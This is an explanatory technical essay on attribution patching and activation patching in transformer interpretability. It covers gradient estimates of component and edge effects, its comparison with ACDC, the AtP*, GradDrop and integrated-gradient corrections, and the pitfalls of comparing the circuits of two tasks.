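# Comparing the circuits of two tasks with attribution patching

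## Circuits, activation patching and what it means for two tasks to share a circuit

Attribution patching estimates how much each part of a neural network contributes to a task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The method gives each part a score, so researchers can run it on two tasks in the same model and compare the scores. If the same parts score highly on both tasks, the model may be using the same mechanism for both.

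It sometimes matters a great deal whether two tasks share a circuit. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compared a language model's scores for making choices with its scores for describing the preferences behind those choices, to find out whether the descriptions and the choices have a common source. Comparing the outputs could not settle this, because a description can be accurate without coming from the process it describes.

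### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each token position as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

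Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the vector at each token's position. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another. Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network made up of thousands of units called neurons, transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is a more probable next token.

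Because outputs add up, a head in layer 2 can feed a block in layer 20 directly. The network is therefore a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons for a finer grain. An edge connects a component to any later component that its output feeds into. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes. The graph that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses for Pythia-410m, a small research model with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 80,581 edges.

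A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Bayat Makou and colleagues define it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. The circuit a search finds under this definition depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures performance, so "the circuit" for a task is always a slightly imprecise phrase.

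### Turning a task into a number

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the task, called indirect object identification, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". A simple way to solve it is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others (the S-inhibition heads) steer later attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

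To measure the behaviour, researchers need a matched pair of prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence above as the clean input. The corrupted input changes the second "John" to "Mary", which flips the right answer to "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which GPT-2 small preferred 99.3% of the time. When they ablated every attention head outside the 26-head circuit, the model kept 87% of that difference.

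Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution counts about the same whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels the effect of anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as components that recognise that a name should come next.

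The logit difference can still mislead. Suppose it is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit will bring the difference to 0, halfway to the clean value, without restoring anything. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this. A single prompt pair is also noisy. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about one logit towards "John" over "Mary", which disappears only when we average over pairs with the roles reversed.

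### Activation patching in both directions

A component's activation is the value it outputs on a particular input. Activation patching swaps in the value from the other prompt and measures what happens to the metric. In the direction known as denoising, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
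3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with the saved clean value and letting everything downstream recompute.
4. Compare the metric with its value in step 2, then repeat from step 3 for the next component.

Noising goes the other way, putting corrupted values into the clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n in this direction as

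effect(n) = metric(clean run with n set to its corrupted value) − metric(clean run)

and average it over many prompt pairs. Each component needs its own run, which is why large sweeps get expensive and why attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, is attractive.

Denoising tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a component C. If C works only when both inputs are correct, noising any of the three components breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C works when either input is correct, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

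Real models contain both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once by replacing their activations with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A test of necessity can therefore make an important component look unnecessary. A test of sufficiency can also mislead, because a late component's clean activation already contains the results of earlier components. Restoring the late component can bring back the answer, while the earlier ones, patched one at a time, appear to have no effect. Anyone comparing two tasks should therefore patch both in the same direction, because otherwise they may mistake a difference in the test for a difference in the model.

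### What the corrupted prompt makes visible

Activation patching finds the circuit for a difference between two prompts, so it misses any computation that is the same in both runs. In the John and Mary pair, every word before the second subject is identical. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations before the second subject are identical too, and patching them changes nothing. The model also has to detect that the text is English and that the sentence calls for a name, but it does this in both runs, so patching will not find it. The method is deliberately designed this way, to isolate one piece of the computation from everything else the model is doing.

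Changing the corrupted prompt changes which difference that is. Heimersheim and Nanda give several options for a clean sentence whose names run "John and Mary … John":

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, the first name in the sentence | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes John, but it is still the second name | The identity of the indirect object, not its position |
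| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and the repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

Comparing two tasks requires choosing a corrupted prompt for each, and the overlap depends on both choices. Suppose a head signals only that some name has occurred twice. With the first row's corruption, the head has the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so its score is zero. With the third row's corruption, it can score highly. If another task relies on the same head, whether the two circuits share it depends on which row the researcher picked, even though the model is the same.

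### Location, function and method

Two tasks can share a circuit in at least three senses, which concern location, function and method. This division is similar to that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compare circuits on structural, functional and representational grounds.

The claim about location is that the same components matter for both tasks. Importance scores can be used to test this, either by counting the components the two circuits share or by computing the similarity between the full sets of scores. This is also the easiest of the claims to satisfy. A component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, as Li and Subramani note. Two tasks may also share components only because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of attention heads between two tasks with yes-or-no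 answers, but acknowledges that the comparison cannot distinguish a shared way of combining evidence from shared processing of the answer.

Two tasks share a circuit in the functional sense if interventions show that the components found for one can also perform the other. Researchers can test this by keeping only task A's circuit intact and checking whether the model still performs task B, or by patching activations from a run on A into a run on B and checking whether the model recovers the right answer. Two tasks can use the same components and still fail these tests. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads that help a model represent the task, and patched their activations into prompts that gave no indication of the task. Activations from differently worded prompts for the same task raised accuracy,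 but activations from a related task, which can use some of the same heads, did not have the same effect.

Two circuits can also be functionally compatible while sharing few components. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found that circuits for tasks such as counting forward through weekdays or months had few neurons in common, yet activations from one could repair another when both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction. They treat shared components and functional compatibility as separate empirical questions, which seems right.

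The most demanding claim is that the two tasks share a method, meaning that both compute the same intermediate information and use it in the same way. A score per component cannot establish this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues more generally that a single number is a limited description of what a representation does. Even a clean patching result does not determine the method. Nanda patched the residual stream in the John and Mary example and found that the information about the second subject sits at that word's position until around layers 7 and 8, then moves to the end of the sentence. The result would look the same whether the model checked for the repeated name before moving the information or moved the name first and checked afterwards.

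To test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, a researcher names an intermediate variable, changes its value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network and checks whether the two outputs agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates proposed variables in this way. Wang and colleagues ran a similar but simpler experiment on the heads that detect the repeated name, and found that these heads pass on the position where the name first appeared rather than the name itself. Patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, which receive the signal. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

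Two of those heads show that tasks can share components without using them in the same way. They are induction heads, which researchers already knew for a different function. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Wang and colleagues confirmed that both heads do this on repeated sequences of random tokens. The two heads therefore contribute to both copying a repeated sequence and indirect object identification, and a list of important components for each task could well include them.

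In the copying task, the induction heads retrieve the answer. In the John and Mary sentence, the word after the first "John" is "and", which is not the answer. The heads' output instead acts as a pointer to the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads use it to turn attention away from that name, leaving "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer, but the later heads clearly use it for something other than copying.

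## How attribution patching estimates the effect of every component at once

Activation patching runs the model separately for each patch. Attribution patching instead predicts each patch's effect from gradients, which measure how steeply the metric rises or falls with each component's activation.

### The first-order estimate

Take one component and call its activation a. On a fixed prompt, with everything before the component held constant, the metric is a function of a, which we can write as M(a). Denoising the component moves a from its corrupted value to its clean value, so the true effect of the patch is

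M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted)

The first term normally requires a run of the model. But if M were a straight line between the two values, the difference would be the slope times the distance moved. Nanda assumes that it is, which amounts to keeping only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the corrupted value:

estimated effect = Σᵢ (a_clean,ᵢ − a_corrupted,ᵢ) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

The activation is usually a vector, and i indexes its entries. The gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ comes from the corrupted run. The formula ignores any curvature in M. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the component.

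Suppose a component outputs two numbers. Its corrupted activation is (0, 3), its clean activation is (2, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The first number rises by 2 at a slope of 0.5, which adds 1.0 to the metric. The second falls by 2 at a slope of −0.2, which adds 0.4, so the estimated effect is 1.4. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, patching this component alone should close a little under a quarter of the gap.

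The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save every activation and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric through the corrupted run, saving the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the results.

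Attribution patching saves computation in step 3 by using a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight. A backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, computing the derivative with respect to every intermediate activation. Training uses these derivatives only to calculate the derivatives for the weights, but attribution patching keeps them, so one pass gives the slopes for every component. Li and Subramani then do step 4 in one line of code.

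### Which run supplies the gradient

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run, which approximates denoising. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run and multiply by the change from clean to corrupted, which approximates noising. Both methods take the same amount of compute. In a linear model the two estimates would differ only in sign, but in a real network the gradient depends on where you measure it.

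The toy circuits from the previous section show how much this can matter. Suppose components A and B each output 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. If the behaviour needs both, we can write the metric as A × B, and its slope with respect to A is B's output. That is 0 on the corrupted run, so A scores 0, and so does B. On the clean run the slope is 1 and both components score −1. If either component is enough, the metric is A + B − A × B and its slope with respect to A is 1 − B, so both components get nonzero scores on the corrupted run and score 0 on the clean run.

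Activation patching gives the same results in each direction, so anyone comparing two tasks should take the gradient on the same kind of run for both. The approximation may also be more accurate in one direction. On the indirect object task in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of the method did notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

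More recent work often uses the clean run, but sign conventions differ. Li and Subramani subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, so a component that helps the model usually gets a negative score. *MIB* subtracts in the opposite order, so the same component gets a positive score. The order doesn't matter within a single analysis, but taking one task's scores from each source would flip the sign of the similarity between the tasks.

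### What it costs

Nanda estimated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes. That makes it about 30,000 times faster.

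Nanda admits that this comparison is a bit unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the heads that mattered at individual positions. The first sweep would take 1,200 runs, so the speed-up would be closer to 300-fold. Exact patching of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes so little compute that there is often little reason to estimate their effects instead.

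Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each token position as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from 2022, on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each node, repeated for every prompt pair. Small components tend to behave more linearly than large ones, so the estimate tends to work better where exact patching would take the most compute.

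### When scores add up

An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, because the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs and the gradient at that sum is the same for every head. In the same way, an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score on a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. A researcher can compute the finest scores once and add them to get the coarser ones. The effects of real patches may not add up this way, because the effects of two heads in the same layer can interact in later layers.

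Adding the scores of components in different layers can count the same effect twice, even when each score is exact. Suppose an early head A outputs a number, a later head B doubles A's output, and the metric is the sum of the two outputs. A outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, so B outputs 0 and 2. Patching A raises the metric by 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 goes through B. Patching B raises it by 2. This toy model is linear, so attribution patching computes both effects exactly. The two scores sum to 5, but patching both heads together raises the metric by only 3, because B's contribution of 2 is included in both scores.

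We should therefore be wary of statements like "40% of the attribution is in the middle layers", because the total counts some effects several times. It counts them more often when the circuit is a long chain than when its components work in parallel.

### Averaging over prompts

Because scores from a single prompt pair are noisy, researchers average them over many pairs. They can take the absolute value either after averaging or before. The order matters when a component's effect changes sign between prompts. For example, a head that always favours the first name in the sentence might raise the logit difference by 2 when the first name is the right answer and lower it by 2 when the second name is. Over a balanced set of prompts, its signed scores average 0 even though it affects every prompt, while its absolute scores average 2.

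Kramár and colleagues measured how common this is with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The imaginary head has a ratio of 1, and a head that always pushes in the same direction has a ratio of 0. They found frequent cancellation on the indirect object task and worried that it could hide important components when combined with imprecise estimates. They therefore took absolute values before averaging, but did not test how much this improved the results.

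With absolute values, random fluctuations no longer cancel out, so a component with no consistent effect still gets a positive score. Absolute values also hide the direction of the effect, which can be informative. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) examined the signed scores of connections in the indirect object circuit. Connections from name mover heads had mostly negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while connections from negative name movers, which reduce the logit of the right answer, had mostly positive scores. If a head helps with one task and hinders another, absolute scores will make it look as if it does the same job in both. I would therefore want to see both the signed and absolute averages before drawing conclusions from a comparison, since a large difference in their magnitudes shows that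 a component's role varies from prompt to prompt.

Both averages understate the importance of a component that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that had an effect only for one particular name, and averaging over all names makes such nodes look unimportant.

### Scoring the connections

A component's score doesn't show where its output goes. Path patching measures this exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines it as replacing the activation that passes along one edge and measuring the change in the metric. The receiving component gets the sender's output from the other prompt, while every other component gets the usual one. This takes one forward pass per edge, and GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

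The first-order estimate carries over easily. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v,

edge score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (gradient of M at v's input)

where the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and summing. This works because v's input is a sum of everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. If u's contribution changes by some amount, the input changes by the same amount, so the gradient at v's input applies to every sender. That gradient has to include only the effects that pass through v. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the residual stream that only v reads, and taking the gradient with respect to the copy.

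In the toy model with heads A and B, the edge from A to B scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the edge from A directly to the output scores 1. They add up to A's score of 3, so two thirds of A's effect goes through B.

One backward pass is still enough, but each pair of sender and receiver needs its own dot product, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B these dot products already take more compute than the activation differences and gradients that go into them.

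Nanda tried edge scores on the John and Mary task. An attention head has three kinds of input: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Most edges scored close to zero, and the highest-scoring ones included some connections that researchers had found by hand. One of the induction heads mostly affected the S-inhibition heads. One S-inhibition head received its values largely from the heads that detect the repeated name and affected the queries of the name movers, which fits its role of steering their attention. That induction head had no high-scoring incoming edges. In the known circuit it depends on a head that attends to the previous token, but that head behaves the same way on both prompts, so its edge to the induction head scores zero.

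Researchers sometimes turn edge scores back into component scores. *Beyond Patching* describes doing this by adding the absolute scores of all the edges that touch a component. This sum differs from the component's own score. In the toy model, B has one incoming and one outgoing edge, each with a score of 2, so it would get 4 instead of 2. Summing raises the score of a component in the middle of a heavily connected chain more than that of a component at the end.

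### The comparison with ACDC in 2023

When edge attribution patching appeared, the leading automated way to find a circuit was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had introduced a few months earlier. ACDC uses real patches, one edge at a time:

1. Start with the full graph and go through the components from the output back to the input.
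2. At each component, take an incoming edge and replace its activation with the corrupted value.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it. Then go on to the next edge.

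The edges that survive form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested this on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But it tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the metric and the threshold. ACDC also tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so the order in which it tests them can change the result, as it did in one of the team's experiments.

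Syed and colleagues replaced the search with a ranking. They ranked every edge by its absolute attribution score, averaged over prompt pairs, and kept the k edges with the highest scores. They compared this method with ACDC on three tasks: indirect object identification, Greater-Than, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They treated the published circuits for these tasks as correct. For every value of k, they plotted the share of the circuit's edges they had kept against the share of other edges they had wrongly kept.

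Edge attribution patching had the best curve on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results, but matching ACDC with two forward passes and one backward pass is still impressive. The test also treated circuits found by hand as the correct answers. Conmy and colleagues, who had used the same kind of test, warned that such circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

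The estimates were not accurate enough to explain this result. On the documentation task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge directly, the estimated and true effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. I don't think the slope shows this, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which produces a slope of about 0.52 even when both sets of scores have the same spread. The method did overestimate the effects of some edges, but the overall pattern looks more like scatter than a consistent doubling.

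Estimated and true effects can agree much more closely than this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 between them in GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots, but finds clear disagreements in a second robot model.

The rough estimates probably recovered circuits so well because the test only required the right edges to rank near the top. On the indirect object task, only six edges from outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. A ranking like this can be right even when the individual scores have large errors. Those errors matter more for a similarity measure that uses the sizes of the scores, so success at finding circuits is only limited evidence that the scores are accurate enough for comparing two tasks.

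The method also restricts the choice of metric. KL divergence from the full model's output is zero on the unpatched clean run and can never be negative. The clean run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that survived the ranking gave better results than the ranking alone, and recommended combining the two methods this way.

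Both approaches are still in use. A later version of edge attribution patching, which uses integrated gradients, performs best on average on the *MIB* benchmark. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC in 2026 to extract the 75 circuits in their main experiment.

### Checking the estimates with real patches

Nanda's original write-up describes attribution patching as "an exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique". It is meant to narrow down the candidate components, which the researcher then tests with activation patching or a stricter method, not to replace those tests. Missing an important component is therefore worse than flagging an unimportant one, because activation patching will show that the unimportant one doesn't matter.

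Kramár and colleagues rank the components by the absolute value of their estimates, then actually patch them in that order, starting with the largest. This is manageable because researchers usually care about only a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the results of these patches to adjust the estimates for unpatched components.

Checking the top of the list works well for finding one task's circuit. It is less reassuring when we compare two tasks using all their scores, because most of those scores are unchecked estimates. We can also miss a component that matters for both tasks if its estimate is wrongly close to zero for just one of them.

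## When the estimates are wrong and how they are corrected

Attribution patching goes wrong when the metric curves between the corrupted activation and the clean one. Suppose a component outputs a single number x, and the metric is the sigmoid function

M(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which is almost flat when x is very negative or very positive and steep in between. If x is −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, patching in the clean value raises the metric from 0.018 to 0.881, a true change of 0.863. But the slope at −4 is only 0.0177, so the first-order estimate is 6 × 0.0177 = 0.106, about an eighth of the true effect. The gradient at the clean end would put the size of the effect at 0.630, which is closer but still too low.

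### Large patches

The error depends on how far x moves as well as on the shape of the curve. If x moved only from −4 to −3.5, the estimate would be 0.009 and the true change 0.011, an error of 22% instead of 88%. Replacing a whole residual stream usually changes the network's state much more than replacing one attention head's output, so estimates for the residual stream tend to be worse. Zhang and Wang measured median errors of 4% to 7% for heads in four models. For the residual stream, the medians were 42% in GPT-2 small and 45% in Pythia-410M.

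Layer normalisation can also make the estimates wrong. It divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. The clean and corrupted vectors often have similar sizes but point in different directions, so the divisor may barely change, but a straight-line estimate of it can be badly wrong. Nanda recommends holding the divisor fixed during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help with residual-stream patches in particular, but did not test it. They suggest running real patches on whole layers, since there are usually few enough layers to make this practical.

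### Saturated attention

An attention head takes the dot product of a query with the key at each position, then applies a softmax to turn the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its dot product with the query. The example could therefore describe a head whose attention to one token rises from 1.8% to 88.1%. On the corrupted input, the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the key have almost no effect, so the gradient can't be used to predict the effect of a large change.

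Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, with the gradient taken on the clean run, it works like this:

1. Save the queries from the corrupted run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and compute the new attention weights.
3. Subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights.

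In the sigmoid example, the attention weight is itself the metric, so the gradient in step 3 is 1 and the corrected estimate has exactly the right size, 0.863. In a real network, the method still uses a first-order estimate for everything after the softmax.

Correcting the estimates for keys takes more work, because each key affects the attention weights at every later position. The compute for a naive calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key rescales all the other weights for a given query by the same factor, and a shortcut based on this makes the compute grow with the square instead. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys then takes less compute than two forward passes.

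Kramár and colleagues tested the softmax repair on Pythia-12B with a prompt that names a city and asks for its country. Ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. The repair corrected many of these errors and accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement on attention components.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, a modest error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total far too small. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

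The relative error can be even larger when the indirect route is saturated. If the component in the sigmoid example also has a direct effect of −0.1, the true total effect is 0.763, but the estimate is 0.106 − 0.1 = 0.006.

The second repair in AtP\*, called GradDrop, disrupts such cancellations. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recomputes every score, and repeats this for each layer. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of its scores and divides by the number of layers minus one, because a component's score is always zero when its own layer is dropped.

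Suppose the network has four layers, with the component in layer 1 and the sigmoid in layer 3. Dropping layer 1 gives 0, dropping layer 2 or 4 gives 0.006, and dropping layer 3 leaves only the direct effect, with an absolute value of 0.1. The combined score is 0.112 / 3 = 0.037. This is far below the true 0.763, but it is six times the original score and may rank the component high enough that a researcher patches it and measures its true effect. GradDrop is therefore better for finding components than for measuring their effects, and it also discards the sign of each effect.

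On the city prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that the ordinary method had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. This fits the explanation that their direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

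GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, the softmax repair alone for attention components over many prompts, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons over many prompts. They judged all these methods by how well each ranked the most important components, not by whether the scores had the right size.

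### Integrated gradients

A change in the metric equals the distance moved times the average slope along the way. Integrated gradients estimates that average from the slopes at several points. Dividing the sigmoid example into five equal steps and taking the slope at the middle of each gives 0.031, 0.090, 0.197, 0.248 and 0.159. Multiplying their average by the distance of 6 gives 0.869, close to the true change of 0.863.

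Doing this for one component means blending only its activation between the two values and holding the other inputs fixed. With enough steps, the result should match activation patching. But every component needs several passes. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching would take 1,024 forward passes, so this version is of little use as a shortcut.

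Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the idea affordable by blending the model's inputs instead. Their method, EAP-IG, scores edges as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the difference in every component's output.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in m equal steps from corrupted to clean.
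3. Run the model on each blend, with a backward pass to get the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the gradients over the m runs. For each edge, multiply the sender's output difference by the average gradient at the receiver's input.

If z′ and z are the corrupted and clean embeddings, the score of an edge from u to v is

(u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where k runs from 1 to m, and L is a loss such as the metric with its sign reversed. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as long as in plain edge attribution patching, however many edges the model has. The formula takes each gradient at the end of a step, not in the middle, which would give 0.904 in the sigmoid example. The blended inputs also make it possible to use KL divergence as the loss, because its gradient is zero only at the clean input. *Beyond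 Patching* treats this as a separate variant, which doesn't need a metric designed for the task.

The path that takes less compute changes what the score means, because all the components change together. In the earlier toy circuit where the behaviour needs both A and B, patching A alone has an effect of 0 in one direction and −1 in the other. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the average slope of A × B with respect to A is ½, so each component gets a score of ½. Each component also gets ½ in the circuit where either one is enough. The scores divide the total change sensibly, but they are the same whether the components are both necessary or can replace each other.

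Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with real patches on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the true effects, and more strongly than those of plain edge attribution patching. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges matched the true ranking less well. It generally did better only among the 50 or so most important edges.

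EAP-IG found better circuits than plain edge attribution patching on several tasks, as measured by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit gets corrupted activations. On subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", plain edge attribution patching found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, without which the circuit fails. On indirect object identification, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly exceeded 0.8.

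### Adding the second-order term

Instead of sampling more slopes, Zhang and Wang measure how the slope changes. If δ is the change in the activation, the true effect is

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the table of the metric's second derivatives. In the sigmoid example, the slope at −4 grows at a rate of 0.0170, so the second-order term is ½ × 0.0170 × 6² = 0.306. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.106 to 0.412, which is better but still less than half of 0.863. The full Hessian would be enormous, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

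The size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

A higher score means a less reliable estimate, and the suggested threshold for flagging a component is 0.3. The sigmoid example scores 0.306 / 0.106 = 2.9, so it would be flagged. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of the components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. The score therefore works better for finding components to check than for deciding which estimates to discard.

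An attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small shows the same pattern as the sigmoid. On indirect object identification, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the move into K smaller steps, apply the second-order formula at each one and add the results. The theoretical error bound shrinks as 1/K². In the sigmoid example, five steps give 0.888. Integrated gradients with five midpoints was slightly more accurate in this example and took about half as many backward passes.

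They tested these methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here follows each component's own path. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
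|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
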